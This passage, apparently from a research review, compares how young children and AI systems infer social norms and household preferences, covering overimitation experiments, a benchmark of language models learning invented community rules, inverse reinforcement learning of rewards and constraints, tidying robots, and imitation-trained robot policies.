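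| On purpose, ignoring the child | 1.13 | 0.81 |
| By accident | 0.38 | 0.19 |

Children who were shown the action and children who were ignored both protested more than children who saw the accident. The difference between the first two groups was too small to be statistically reliable. Children needed to see a deliberate action only once and did not need to be taught.

The children inferred a norm where there was none, since the adult had visibly made the action up on the spot. Schmidt and colleagues call this "promiscuous normativity". The children assumed that a deliberate action with no obvious purpose is how the thing is done, which made them learn fast but also led them to invent a rule. This assumption works like the strong priors in inverse reinforcement learning, since one action isn't enough to tell a custom from a whim.

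The effect was modest. An average of 0.81 means children protested in about one task in five, though some may have been too shy to speak. The researchers also defined protest broadly. They counted "You should not do it this way!", but also "Not like this!", telling the adult that the puppet was doing it differently, and showing the puppet the original action. The averages therefore don't show how often a child said that something was *wrong*.

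Schmidt and colleagues add that children can't treat every deliberate action as a norm. The researchers expect children to do so when the action seems to be its own goal. Turning a pan handle inward has an obvious practical purpose, so the experiments are less relevant to it than to, for example, a cook's habit of tapping her spoon twice on the rim of the pot. A three-year-old might conclude that everyone has to tap twice. A robot that made the same assumption would learn many such rules from household video.

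### Whether infants look for a reason

A learner who cares about reasons should notice when circumstances force someone to act oddly. In 2002, György Gergely, Harold Bekkering and Ildikó Király reported what looked like this ability in 14-month-old infants. The infants watched a woman with a blanket round her shoulders switch on a lamp by touching it with her forehead. When her hands were free, 69 percent of the infants later used their own heads on the lamp, compared with 21 percent when she needed both hands to hold the blanket.

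The original explanation was that infants thought a woman must have a good reason for using her head when her hands were free, but that she used it when her hands were full because she had to. A robot could use the same inference to tell whether an operator was careless or was limited by having only one gripper.

Király, Csibra and Gergely later criticized this account in *Beyond rational imitation*, although two of them had proposed it. They wrote that it could not be proved wrong, because it treated both copying and not copying as signs that the infant was reasoning about efficiency. It also did not explain why some infants in the original experiment used their heads on the lamp, since every infant used a hand at least once and so already had an easier method.

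They proposed instead that infants treat an action as a lesson when an adult addresses them. To test this, they divided 69 infants into four groups. In two groups, the woman called the infant by name and made eye contact. In the other two, she walked in, rang a buzzer to get attention, and never looked at or spoke to the infant. Whether the woman's hands were free made a difference only when she had addressed the infant.

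In a follow-up experiment, infants who had seen the lamp light up copied the head touch a week later at similar rates whether or not the woman was in the room, so they probably weren't just trying to please her. Infants copied it less often if she had stopped just short of the lamp and it had stayed dark. Of the 28 infants who copied the action in the four-group experiment, only three used their foreheads, as the woman had. Others used their mouths, noses or cheeks. They seem to have learned something like "use your head", which is more abstract than the movement they saw.

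Others think the infants were doing something simpler. The Max Planck Society's *Young infant imitation not guided by rational thinking* reports on a replication by researchers in Leipzig, who concluded that a distraction during the demonstration probably caused the original difference. Paulus and colleagues propose that seeing an action activates the infant's own motor system, and that what she copies depends on what her body can do.

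Király and colleagues reply that their infants looked at the woman for about as long in every group, and that neither rival explanation predicts a difference between infants she addressed and infants she ignored. Both points help their case, but looking time doesn't show whether an infant is thinking about the blanket. The groups averaged about 17 infants. The infants she ignored also sat twice as far away, and a different adult handed them the lamp. Neither conclusion is therefore secure, though the evidence that infants learn more from someone who addresses them is better than the evidence that they work out her reasons.

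### Copying steps that do nothing

Slightly older children also copy actions they could see are useless. Horner and Whiten (2005), in *Causal knowledge and imitation/emulation switching in chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes) and children*, built two puzzle boxes that differed only in whether the walls were clear. A demonstrator knocked a bolt off the top and pushed a stick into the hole beneath. The demonstrator then opened a door at the front and used the stick to pull out a reward. The stick in the top hole only hit a barrier, which was visible through the walls of the clear box.

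Six young chimpanzees started with the opaque box and put a median of 59 percent of their insertions into the useless top hole. When they moved to the clear box, the median fell to 6 percent. Sixteen children aged three and four copied the useless steps with both boxes.

Lyons, Young and Keil (2007) gave this behaviour its name in *The hidden structure of overimitation*. They trained children to spot unnecessary steps with familiar objects, such as stroking a jar with a feather before opening it. The children still copied unnecessary steps on new objects, even after an adult told them to do only what was needed.

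Psychologists disagree about why children copy unnecessary actions. Lyons and colleagues think children who see an adult do something on purpose automatically assume it is necessary for the result, which would be a mistaken belief about how the box works. *The Social Modulation of Imitation Fidelity in School-Age Children* counts against this explanation. It used familiar objects, whose workings the children should have understood, and 62 percent of the children still copied at least one unnecessary action. Older children copied more, and children who had copied an action later rated it as sillier than children who hadn't copied it did.

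Another explanation is that children copy to get on with the person in front of them. In Horner and Whiten's pilot study, children told the experimenter that the game was about copying her. She left the room during the real trials, and the children copied anyway. *Social Learning in the Real-World* found high rates of copying among children and adults who did not know they were in an experiment and had no contact with the person they copied. It suggested that this fitted a causal explanation better than a social one, which is roughly the opposite of what the school-age study suggests.

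Both motives may operate at different times. In *Evidence for a dual-process account of over-imitation*, children copied kind and unkind models equally until they learned that the task had more than one solution. After that, they preferred to copy the kind model.

Keupp, Behne and Rakoczy (2018) describe a normative explanation, on which the child takes the extra step to be part of how one does the task. Unlike the other explanations, this one implies that anyone who leaves out the step makes a mistake, which is why it is useful to see how children react when a puppet leaves it out. The puppet moved the object to about the same place as the adult had, so a child had little reason to complain that its method didn't work. A wish to please the adult wouldn't explain why the child thought the puppet had to do it the adult's way, although a child might have hoped for approval for speaking up.

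Copying alone doesn't show why a child copies. A child who pokes a stick into the top of the box looks the same whether she thinks it helps, wants to please, or believes it is the proper way. The chimpanzees' efficiency also has a drawback. A learner that skips every step without a visible effect would get the reward faster, but would never learn conventions such as putting the fork on the left.

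### Which of these cues a camera records

The experiments suggest that several cues help children decide whether an action is accidental, forced or required. Butler and colleagues (2015) summarise evidence that young children also enforce norms selectively, depending on the kind of norm and who has broken it. *Young children enforce social norms* attributes this enforcement to children's growing identification with their cultural group.

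Schmidt, Rakoczy and Tomasello (2019), in *Eighteen‐Month‐Old Infants Correct Non‐Conforming Actions by Others*, found that toddlers who have just learned a simple game already correct people who play it differently. Brandom would look for such corrections in a recording as evidence of a norm.

| Cue | First-person video of people together | Solitary chores |
|---|---|---|
| Teaching signals, such as eye contact or "Look!" | Recorded if somebody is teaching, though partly lost without sound | Nobody to teach in the room |
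| Signs of intention | Hands and objects are visible; "Oops!" needs sound | The same, unless someone has cut the failures |
| Constraints, such as full hands | Usually visible | Usually visible |
| Group membership | Partly visible in who is there and how they treat one another | At best a label giving the country or household |
| Correction and protest | Recorded when they happen, if faces and sound survive | Absent |

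A head-mounted camera is good at showing what constrains the wearer's actions. If a woman pushes a drawer shut with her elbow because she is carrying plates, the video shows the plates, and a learner could infer that using an elbow is not part of the custom. The learner could infer this even from footage of someone alone.

Which teaching signals a video captures depends on who wears the camera. A camera on the teacher's head films the pupil but misses the teacher's glance unless the device also tracks her eyes. A camera on the pupil's head would record roughly what the infants in the lamp experiment saw. In most of the kitchen footage, the person doing the task wears the camera, and no pupil is present.

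Paid contributors know they are demonstrating something. But the whole clip is a demonstration, so nothing in it distinguishes the actions they mean to teach, such as turning a handle, from incidental ones, such as scratching their nose.

### Fifty rules that no model could have read about

In *NormGym*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested language models as newcomers to simulated communities with invented rules. A community has six to ten agents on a grid laid out as a café, bank, library or other public place. Each agent has an errand, such as ordering at the counter and then leaving. Simple planning programs control every agent except the newcomer.

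There are 50 possible rules, and one is in force at a time. They come in four families:

- Access (12 rules), for example that everyone must leave by the left door.
- Procedure (11 rules), such as moving only on even-numbered turns.
- Coordination (16 rules), all about the shape of a queue, which may have to zigzag or bend to the left.
- Allocation (11 rules), for example that people in orange shirts leave by one door and people in green by another.

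The rules are deliberately pointless, so a model can't work them out from general knowledge of cafés. Breaking a rule is physically possible and often convenient. Anyone who breaks one gets a red X that everyone can see for one turn.

The newcomer spends 200 steps in the café and updates a written guess about the rule after each one. At least one of the other agents ignores the rule, so there are violations to observe. The newcomer then uses its final guess, which it can no longer revise, in three new episodes in the café and three in a different place. In these episodes, the shortest route always breaks the rule. A run succeeds only if the newcomer finishes its errand without breaking the rule.

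A newcomer can identify a prohibition by watching other people comply, without seeing anyone break it. Six of the rules say which of three doors everybody must use or avoid. Suppose the newcomer knows that one of these six applies. If somebody leaves by the left door and gets no X, that excludes the rule against the left door and the two rules that require a different door, leaving three. If somebody then leaves by the right door, also without an X, only the rule against the bottom door still fits.

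It could do this only because it knew there was a door rule, which a viewer of ordinary footage would not.

### How well the models learned

Success rates, in percent, were as follows.

| Newcomer | Same café | New place |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 55.3 | 51.3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 44.0 | 40.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24.0 | 16.7 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, told the rule | 90.7 | 88.7 |
| Best person for each rule | 88.0 | 88.0 |

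Four smaller open models scored between 0 and 4 percent. The errands were easy for the best model, Claude Opus 5, which completed 95.7 percent of its goals in the café. GPT-5.6 Sol's score more than doubled when it knew the rule, so most of its difficulty was in finding the rule, not obeying it. By contrast, the models in NormAct seemed to know the norms already but often failed to apply them.

What the two best models did learn carried over well to new places, which suggests that they had learned a rule and not just a safe route through the café. By contrast, a conventional reinforcement learner trained on each rule for a million steps succeeded in at most 12.7 percent of runs in the café and 2.0 percent elsewhere.

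Fifty adults each tried two rules from a set of 25, so about four people attempted each rule, and Li and colleagues report only the best result. The human figure therefore shows that people can solve the task, but not how well a typical person does.

The models' guesses improved most after they were punished with an X themselves, less after someone else was punished, and hardly at all after others complied. In one run, GPT-5.6 Sol guessed that nobody may move within six squares of a member of another group. Over the next 56 steps it saw other agents make 173 such moves without punishment, but it kept that guess until it received an X itself. Most human participants reported relying on what they saw others do, or on that and their own mistakes about equally.

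The way the models received their evidence may explain some of this. Each model's memory held the last ten steps plus up to five earlier steps that had involved a penalty, so it lost older examples of compliance but kept older violations. Judging by their description, the prompts also stated the newcomer's own penalties in words but showed other agents' penalties as marks in the picture. A model with a longer memory and a written list of everybody's penalties might learn more from others. But those 173 moves included recent ones that the model could see.

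Li and colleagues tried to fix this weakness by training a small open model on 33 of the rules and testing it on the other 17. Success rose from 0 to 13.7 percent when they trained the model both to choose its own actions and to judge other agents' actions. The model still learned almost nothing from other agents' actions during a run.

Like the children, the models invented rules. When Li and colleagues broke Claude Opus 5's final guesses down into separate statements, 43 percent described rules that the community didn't have, such as keeping out of the area around a doorway. GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models tested, did the classification, so the exact share is uncertain. The scoring also penalized extra caution only lightly. A newcomer lost 20 points for a violation and 0.1 for each step, so a ten-step detour to obey an imaginary rule meant losing one point.

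GPT-5.6 Sol, at least, didn't succeed just by copying whatever others do. Li and colleagues took eight rules that it had followed perfectly and gave all the other agents an extra, irrelevant habit, such as pausing after every move. The model still scored 100 percent on six of the eight and never mistook the habit for the rule. On one of the other two, it interpreted the pauses as a sign of queueing and missed the rule about the door.

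### What the comparison can support

NormGym differs from learning from video in several ways. The newcomer can act and see what happens, whereas a model trained on recordings sees only what the camera wearer did. In NormGym, someone always breaks the rule, and punishment is immediate and unmistakable. The newcomer also knows that there is a rule to find. Household footage mostly shows people complying, and the models learned least from watching compliance. The result makes it seem less likely that a model could infer what people expect of one another by watching silent chores.

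But NormGym tests what models work out within a single run of 200 steps, with their weights fixed. Training on millions of clips could pick up regularities that a newcomer with a ten-step memory would miss, a possibility NormGym doesn't test.

Comparing the models with the children is harder still. Children in the puppet experiment counted as succeeding when they announced a rule that didn't exist, but NormGym would mark such a rule as spurious. The psychologists measured whether children would correct someone else, while the models in NormGym could only move or wait, so nobody knows whether they would have corrected anyone. The children had also spent three years being corrected and seeing others corrected. Their quick inference from a single action may depend on that evidence, which is largely missing from recordings of adults doing chores alone.

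## Experiments that infer rewards, constraints and tidying preferences from human behaviour

Footage of adults doing chores alone contains few corrections, so a learner has to infer norms from what people do, what they avoid and how they leave a room. Researchers have built algorithms that use all of this evidence, and have tested many of them in small simulated worlds. Because the researchers choose what each simulated person cares about, they can check which preferences an algorithm recovers, which it misses and which it infers wrongly.

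### What a room reveals about the people who use it

An unbroken vase in the middle of a busy room suggests that people have been walking round it. Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2019), in *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World*, turned this idea into a form of inverse reinforcement learning that needs no demonstrations. A robot enters a room in which a simulated person, Alice, has been acting for some time. It sees how the room looks now but not what she did. The algorithm assumes that her reward is a weighted sum of features of the room, such as the number of broken vases, and estimates the weights θ in four steps:

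1. Start with a guess at θ.
2. Simulate what Alice could have done up to now if the guess were right, using the Boltzmann model.
3. Weight each simulated past by its probability, given the guess and the present state of the room. A past that ends with a broken vase gets no weight, because the vase is intact.
4. Adjust θ to make the remaining pasts more probable, and repeat.

The result is the θ that makes the present state s₀ most probable, summing over every past τ that leads to it:

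maximise p(s₀ | θ) = Σ p(τ | θ)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that Alice crosses the room four times and half of the quickest routes go over the vase. If she didn't mind breaking it, the vase would survive with probability 0.5⁴, or 1 in 16. If she took care to avoid it, it would almost certainly survive. An intact vase is therefore about 16 times as likely if she took care. If none of her quickest routes went near the vase, it would survive either way, and the robot could learn nothing from its condition.

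Shah and colleagues then gave the robot tasks that left something out, such as going to a purple door, with no mention of the vase. The robot combined the reward for the task with the reward it had inferred for Alice, and went round the vase. In another room it had no task, but it inferred from two apples in a basket that it should harvest more. Under two simpler methods, which penalise the robot for changing things, it never harvested any. Under one of these, it also broke a toy train that ran round a track, because this kept the train from changing position.

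The inferred rewards were less sensible than the robot's behaviour. Alice's routes to her door usually crossed a carpet, so the algorithm gave carpets a small positive weight, although she had no interest in them. In another room, she had used one of two batteries to keep the toy train running. The algorithm inferred that she liked the train to run and disliked batteries. Either preference would lead her to put a battery in the train, so the state of the room gave the algorithm little basis for telling them apart. The robot did what Alice wanted there, but in a different house the same reward would give it a reason to get rid of spare batteries.

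The algorithm failed in a room where the vase stood far from any route Alice would take. It gave broken vases a weight near zero, and the robot broke the vase on the way to its own goal. The algorithm did better when Shah and colleagues withheld Alice's starting point and had it treat every starting point as equally likely. Some of the simulated pasts then took her through the vase, so the intact vase counted as evidence against breaking it, and the robot avoided it. In the first room, the weight on carpets fell to almost zero. But Alice had never come near the distant vase, so the robot spared it because of simulated journeys she hadn't made. It would have spared a worthless cardboard box in the same place, provided that crushed boxes were among the algorithm's features.

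The inference also depends on how long the robot assumes Alice has been in the room. If it assumes too long, the intact vase becomes stronger evidence of care, but two apples in a basket suggest that she hardly wants apples, since she could have picked many more. A household robot would have the same difficulty interpreting a clean counter, which is better evidence of tidiness after three days of cooking than after an hour in which nobody cooked.

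Shah and colleagues specified the features of each room and the exact effects of every action by hand, which they call unrealistic assumptions. If the list of features left out the angle of pan handles, the algorithm couldn't learn any preference about that angle. Without a model of what happens when nobody intervenes, it couldn't tell a cushion that somebody has straightened from one that nobody has sat on.

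The idea still suggests a use for first-person video, even when it doesn't show anyone tidying. The EPIC-KITCHENS volunteers started recording just before they entered the kitchen, so their first few seconds should show how the household had left it. Those frames show the results of unfilmed tidying, but little about the reasons for it. Scissors may be in their drawer only because nobody has needed them recently. Shah and colleagues suggest modelling a room as the work of several people who have different tasks but share a wish to leave certain things intact. That would come closer to a norm, although people can share a wish without expecting anything of one another.

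### Shortcuts that nobody takes

Norms that forbid things leave few traces in footage, but if people keep taking a longer route, that is evidence that something rules out the shorter one. Scobee and Sastry (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, start from a known reward, such as keeping the route short, and calculate how likely each route would be if nothing were forbidden. They then look for the constraint that rules out as much of this expected behaviour as possible without ruling out anything people did.

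Suppose there are three ways across a kitchen and ten people all walk round the table. If one of the other routes is forbidden, their choice becomes more probable because fewer alternatives remain. The expected shares in the data table are invented.

| Route | Expected share if nothing is forbidden | Effect of forbidding it on the probability of the ten crossings |
|---|---|---|
| Between the cook and the stove | 0.6 | About 9,500 times higher |
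| Round the table | 0.3 | Falls to zero, since all ten people went that way |
| Out through the garden | 0.1 | About 2.9 times higher |

Nobody went through the garden either, but few people would have anyway, so this is hardly evidence of a rule against it. The same problem arose in Scobee and Sastry's simulation, in which walkers crossed a nine-by-nine grid from the bottom left corner to the bottom right. One of the real constraints forbade moving diagonally up and to the left. The algorithm didn't find it, because hardly anyone heading for the bottom right corner would make that move.

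An algorithm that only maximized the probability of the demonstrations would forbid everything people hadn't done. Scobee and Sastry avoid this by adding one constraint at a time and stopping when the next would improve the predictions too little. In their simulations, the algorithm inferred more false constraints when the stopping rule accepted smaller improvements, and fewer when it had more demonstrations to learn from.

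They also tried the method on recordings of 16 volunteers walking round an obstacle on the floor. They had estimated the reward from people crossing the same space without the obstacle. Household footage rarely allows this kind of before-and-after comparison. From the volunteers' paths, the algorithm correctly inferred that there was something in the middle of the floor, but it also marked as forbidden three squares that were not part of the obstacle.

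The method treats physical limits and rules alike. In Scobee and Sastry's example, a speed limit keeps a car from exceeding 100 kilometres an hour, and its engine keeps it from accelerating above 4 metres per second squared. The algorithm could find both limits, but it couldn't identify which one the driver was able to break. Applied to footage of people too short to reach the top shelf in a kitchen, it might mark that shelf as forbidden.

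It also requires every demonstration to obey the constraint. If one person squeezed between the cook and the stove, the algorithm could not infer that the route is forbidden, even if everyone else avoided it. This makes it a poor fit for norms, because people sometimes break norms they still hold.

McPherson, Stocking and Sastry (2021), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference from Stochastic Demonstrations*, extended the approach to actions with uncertain results and estimated the person's risk tolerance along with the constraint. They describe information about constraints as "tacitly contained" in what an expert does. Judging by the diagonal move that the earlier algorithm missed, this is true mainly of constraints that stop the expert from doing something they would otherwise do.

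### Prohibitions that hold whatever the task

Watching people do different tasks in the same place gives more chances to see them run into a prohibition. Chou, Berenson and Ozay (2018), in *Learning Constraints from Demonstrations*, looked for constraints that several tasks share, such as keeping away from the scene of a car accident whatever the destination. They also analysed which parts of a constraint can be learned from demonstrations. Kim, Swamy and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations*, give the household example of a kitchen robot that shouldn't break a plate, whether it is making a sandwich or clearing the table.

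Their algorithm alternates between two competing programs. The first searches for the policy that earns the most reward while respecting the current guess at the constraint, and the second searches for a constraint that this policy breaks more than the expert does. The guesses improve as the programs take turns. When there are several tasks, the first program trains a separate policy for each, but a single constraint has to cover them all, so it can't forbid what the expert did in any of them.

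Kim and colleagues tested this in a simulated maze whose walls a small walking robot could pass through for a penalty. The robot had ten tasks with different starting points and destinations. When the algorithm learned from only one task, it inferred walls that didn't exist and would have made more than half of the tasks impossible. Learning ten constraints separately and then combining them didn't help. Learning one constraint from all ten tasks together approximately recovered the real walls.

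Recovering the constraint exactly takes far more variety. Kim and colleagues prove that it can be done with as many distinct expert policies as there are pairs of states and actions, provided that every expert is optimal and could have gained more reward by breaking the constraint. A toy kitchen with ten states and four actions would need 40 such policies to meet this condition. The researchers consider this too demanding, and prove a weaker result that applies to new tasks resembling the old ones. On those tasks, a learner that has seen enough earlier tasks will, on average, be about as safe as the expert.

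The demonstrators in the maze were programs trained to respect its walls, and the algorithm was given the reward for every task. Household footage doesn't include rewards, but paid chore videos come with the name of the assigned task, which partly indicates what the person was trying to do.

A constraint that someone follows across tasks may still be specific to that person. Someone who is afraid of a spider behind the fridge will avoid that corner whether she is cooking, cleaning or feeding the cat, and an algorithm that compared her tasks would infer a strict rule against going there. Comparing her with her flatmates would help, although they may all avoid the corner for the same reason.

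### What a score learned from first-person video rewards

Researchers who work with real video seldom have a list of features or constraints to choose from, so they usually train a neural network to turn each frame into a list of numbers that describes its contents. In *R3M*, Nair, Rajeswaran and colleagues (2022) trained such a network on Ego4D, partly to match video with language and partly to recognise which frames are close together in time.

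*Investigating Pre-Training Objectives for Generalization in Vision-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2024) sets out the timing part in an adapted form. The network sees a frame, another from three steps later and another from six steps later. Training lowers this loss:

loss = −log [ exp(y·q₃) / (exp(y·q₃) + exp(y·q₆) + Σ exp(y·q′₃)) ]

Here y is the description of the present frame, q₃ and q₆ describe the two later frames, and q′₃ stands for frames from other examples. The loss is low when y is much more similar to q₃ than to the rest. Frames close in time therefore end up with similar descriptions, and the distance between two descriptions partly reflects how long people take to get from one scene to the other.

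R3M's network only gives the robot a description of what its camera sees. A robot arm using R3M learned a range of tasks in a cluttered apartment from 20 demonstrations, so any care in its movements would have come mainly from those demonstrations. VIP, another 2022 system that learned from Ego4D, gives the robot a higher reward as its camera image gets closer to a picture of the finished task.

A score of this kind can favour progress over careful conduct. Suppose a robot carrying a cup starts 10 units from the goal picture and earns the reduction in distance at each step. If it goes straight there in five steps of 2 units, pushing past someone on the way, it earns 10. If it first waits three steps for the person to pass, it also earns 10. If later rewards are discounted by a factor of 0.9 per step, pushing past earns about 8.2 and waiting about 6.0. Bumping into the person lowers the score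 only if the collision delays the cup or shows in the final image.

These scores have some merit, because the care people take also affects the timing of their videos. If people usually turned the handle inward before leaving the stove, frames with the handle in would tend to come later than frames with it out, and a network could learn to treat turning it as progress. A goal picture can also show the result of following a norm, such as scissors back in a drawer. This helps with norms about how a room should end up, but much less with norms about conduct on the way, such as waiting for someone or carrying a knife point down, because the final picture looks the same either way. The gains Nair and colleagues report are in task success, which doesn't distinguish a robot that waits from one that pushes past.

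### Where things belong, and according to whom

Tidying suits these methods better than courtesy does because its results stay visible, but people disagree about what counts as tidy. NeatNet (2021) infers one user's taste from scenes they have arranged and predicts where they would put other objects. Housekeep (2022) tests whether a simulated robot can identify misplaced objects and put them where a group of people said such objects belong. Its scores therefore reflect something closer to a shared expectation than to one person's preference. Even that agreement may not amount to a norm, since people who agree on where a mug goes may not mind if somebody puts it elsewhere.

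TidyBot uses a language model to infer general rules from a few examples of where one user puts things. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *RoboTidy*, compared TidyBot with their own system in simulated household scenes. Their system infers a sorting rule from the containers in a room and their contents, then applies it to new objects. In one version of the test it sees two correctly placed objects per container, and in another it sees no examples. An object counts as correctly placed if it goes into any container that the annotators accepted.

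The annotators decided in advance which containers were acceptable for each object and which was best. They judged by visible attributes such as material, and by function, safety and hygiene, so sharp tools belong in a closed container and clean clothes in a wardrobe. The answers record what the annotators found acceptable, so a resident's habit of keeping scissors in the fruit bowl would probably count as an error. Sun and colleagues nevertheless say this approach accounts for the preferences of different households.

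Sun and colleagues report that their system chose containers accurately even without examples from the household. This is evidence that a vision-language model has learned how people generally sort things, but it doesn't show that the system can infer a particular household's preferences.

Lee, Park and colleagues (2026), in *An Agentic Framework for Proactive Robots with Procedural Assistance Memory*, focus on one person's routine. They point out that when someone sets out a mug, the scene doesn't show whether they want coffee or hot water for tea. Their system records a user at a desk. At the end of each day, a vision-language model reviews the video and any feedback, then updates a written memory of what help the user needs at each stage. The stages matter because a user with an empty bowl needs cereal before breakfast but needs the bowl cleared away afterwards. Over five days, the delay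 before the system first chose the right task fell from about five seconds to one. When the user switched to a different routine, with vitamins instead of cereal, the memory recovered after one update.

That is quick, but the system had to observe the new routine first. Its memory holds rules about one person's habits, such as bringing cereal when the user brings out an empty bowl. If she gives up cereal because her doctor has told her to eat less sugar, the memory will eventually reflect that she has stopped eating it, but this won't stop the robot from bringing her biscuits.

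### What a robot has to ask

Other facts about a household may never show in anyone's behaviour on camera. *EgoAsk* (Hu, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who tells a robot to "put my cup back". The robot may recognise all the cups on the table without knowing which is hers or where it goes.

Their system shares the user's view through smart glasses and asks her questions while she handles an object. To choose a question, a language model goes through household jobs that involve the object and looks for missing facts that could change how the robot does them. For each fact, it proposes two possible answers and explains what the robot would do differently. It then gives each open question two ratings from 0 to 2, one for relevance to what the user is doing and one for usefulness. The system asks the question with the highest product of the two ratings. While she drinks,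 it might ask, "What do you usually drink from this cup?"

Typical questions concern who owns an object, what they use it for, where they keep it and whether others may use it. For a cup, weeks of video might well show what the user usually drinks from it and which shelf it is usually kept on. Ownership is harder to infer, and permission is harder still, because if only the user ever touches the cup, the others may be respecting a rule or may simply prefer their own cups.

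Hu and colleagues had 18 people put away everyday objects in a laboratory arranged as a home. In one round, participants chose what to tell the robot. In another, the robot asked questions after they had finished, and in another it asked while they were tidying. Participants rated the burden of keeping track of what information the robot still needed at 4.67 out of 7 when they chose what to tell it, 2.87 when it asked afterwards and 2.72 when it asked during the task. Eleven of the 18 preferred being asked during the task, although some found the questions disruptive.

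The interviews bear more directly on what people leave unsaid. One participant didn't realise that the robot needed to know a laptop's role in working and studying at home until it asked about the laptop. The participant described usage and usual location as things "I basically wouldn't say on my own". Another had never thought of explaining what different cups were for. Both cases fit what Collins calls mismatched saliences.

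Another person described putting small objects down "without thinking". A learner that treated every placement in a video as a preference would wrongly infer rules from placements like these.

The study measured the burden of teaching the robot but didn't test whether the robot gave better help afterwards. It also didn't compare participants' answers with what a model could have inferred from video alone. It is therefore better evidence that people leave such things unsaid than that watching can't reveal them. Participants had to imagine that the home and the objects, which the researchers had supplied, were their own, so they may have invented some of the habits they described.

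Each answer also comes from only one person. Hu and colleagues' system stores each fact with the user it concerns, which suits "I only use this cup for drinking water". But "nobody else may use my cup" is about how other people should behave, and the rest of the household may agree, may never have heard of the rule or may think it silly. To establish whether this is a norm in Bicchieri's sense, a robot would have to ask everyone in the household what they expect of one another as well as what they like.

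### Which parts of a demonstration are required

A video of someone closing a drawer by its handle doesn't show whether pushing the front would have been just as good. In *KnowDemo*, Gao, Zhan and colleagues (2026) try to separate what a task requires from what the demonstrator happened to do. A vision-language model is given a single video and records the conditions that must hold, such as a banana being in the drawer and the drawer being shut. It also records how the person met them and what else would have been acceptable. Other software then generates simulated robot demonstrations of the acceptable variants and discards any that fail a condition.

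The system used a video of somebody putting a banana in a drawer to produce some demonstrations in which the robot closed the drawer by its handle and others in which it pushed the front. It used a video of two pieces of fruit going onto a plate to produce demonstrations that placed them in either order. Gao and colleagues trained robot policies on these demonstrations, and the policies completed three real tasks in 50 to 70 percent of trials, with 20 trials per task.

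A single video can't show what else would have been acceptable, so most of that information must come from the model's general knowledge. Gao and colleagues acknowledge this, and their system separates what it observed in the video from what it deduced by common sense. They also say that their checks only test a demonstration against the inferred conditions and can't establish that those conditions capture the intended task.

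A system built this way would probably classify many norms as free choices. It treats the order of two steps as required only if one step produces something that the other needs. Pieces of fruit can therefore go onto a plate in any order, and a grandfather's bowl and a child's bowl can go onto the table in either order, although in some families it would be rude to serve the child first. Another such norm might be opening a drawer by its handle because fingers leave marks on the varnish. The system can express conditions such as where objects are, which way they face and whether the gripper has let go, so it could represent a rule that the pan handle points inward but not a rule that the grandfather eats first.

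Gao and colleagues suggest that several demonstrations of each task would improve the inferred conditions. For the two bowls, the most useful demonstrations would be those where the child sits nearer to the person serving. If people serve the child first whenever that is easier, the order is probably a matter of convenience. If they keep reaching past the child to serve the grandfather, the robot has good reason to ask whether the family has a rule about who is served first.

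## Controlled tests of robot policies trained by imitation

The KnowDemo system works out a list of what a task requires before any robot trains on it. Most robot policies learn directly from recorded movements, without such a list. To find out what these policies have learned, researchers have to change the situation and watch what the robot does.

### What behaviour cloning optimises

Many of these policies are *vision-language-action models* (VLAs), which turn camera images and an instruction into robot movements. Engineers usually start with a vision-language model already trained on web text and pictures, then train it on demonstrations by behaviour cloning. At each training step, the model predicts the next stretch of movement from the images, the instruction and the arm's position. The training program then adjusts the model slightly to reduce the *loss*, which measures how far the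 prediction is from what the demonstrator did.

A robot policy trained by imitation learns a precaution only if someone demonstrated it, the policy's inputs show when it is needed, and leaving it out would noticeably raise the training loss.

If no operator ever turned a pan handle inward, the model has no example to copy, and training doesn't penalize it for leaving the handle sticking out. The same is true of holding back. *VLA Policies Do Not Know When Not to Act* (2026) points out that behaviour cloning pairs every training input with a demonstrated action, so it doesn't specify what a robot should do when nobody has asked for anything. The robot might hold still, or it might carry out some task that the scene allows. The usual evaluation wouldn't reveal this, because it measures only how often a robot completes requested tasks.

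Suppose an operator turns the handle whenever she hears a child in the next room, which is half the time. The DROID recordings have no sound, so they would show the same stove whether or not the child was there. A policy trained on them could at best turn the handle about half the time, regardless of the child.

The effect on the loss is harder to see. *APT* (2026) works it out for the instruction, in data where the images nearly always reveal which task is coming. Write a for the action, v for the images, ℓ for the instruction, and H for uncertainty:

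H(a | v) − H(a | v, ℓ) ≤ H(ℓ | v) ≤ ε

The left side is the smallest extra loss a policy can have if it ignores the instruction. It can't exceed ε, the uncertainty about the instruction that remains given the images. If ε is tiny, a policy that ignores the instruction can do almost as well in training as one that uses it. *APT* argues that training tends toward the policy that ignores the instruction, because it is simpler.

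The same reasoning applies to a visible child. Suppose, with invented numbers, that people turn the handle 95 percent of the time when a child is in view and 50 percent of the time otherwise. The table shows the lowest average loss a policy could reach on that one choice, where loss is −log of the probability the policy assigned to what the person did.

| Clips with a child in view | Policy that uses the child | Policy that ignores the child |
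|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.688 | 0.693 |
| 1 in 2 | 0.446 | 0.588 |

When a child appears in one clip out of a hundred, ignoring the child raises the loss by less than 1 percent. When a child appears in half the clips, it raises the loss by about a third. Both figures cover only the moment of choosing, since a policy that ignored the child would predict the reaching, lifting and pouring just as well. A large model with enough training can still learn from a difference as small as the first, but the training signal is weak. Collections of adults cooking alone provide the weakest signal in this range.

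### Copying something that goes along with the reason

A policy can also learn a precaution and attach it to the wrong cue. De Haan, Jayaraman and Levine called this "causal misidentification" in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (2019). The standard example is a car whose dashboard has a light that comes on when the driver brakes. *Causal Machine Learning* (2022), a survey, explains that a model trained on pictures that include the dashboard can learn to brake only when the light is already on. Its training error is low because the light and braking nearly always occur together in the recordings, but on the road it would never start to brake. *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding* (2025) describes the real hazard, such as a pedestrian, as the hidden common cause of the braking and the light.

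The extra information made that policy worse, because a model that couldn't see the dashboard would have had to rely on its view of the road. De Haan and colleagues saw signs of the problem in natural imitation tasks but tested their remedy only in simpler, synthetic ones. In *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020), the misleading cue is the demonstrator's previous action, which a policy can infer when it receives the last few frames as well as the current one.

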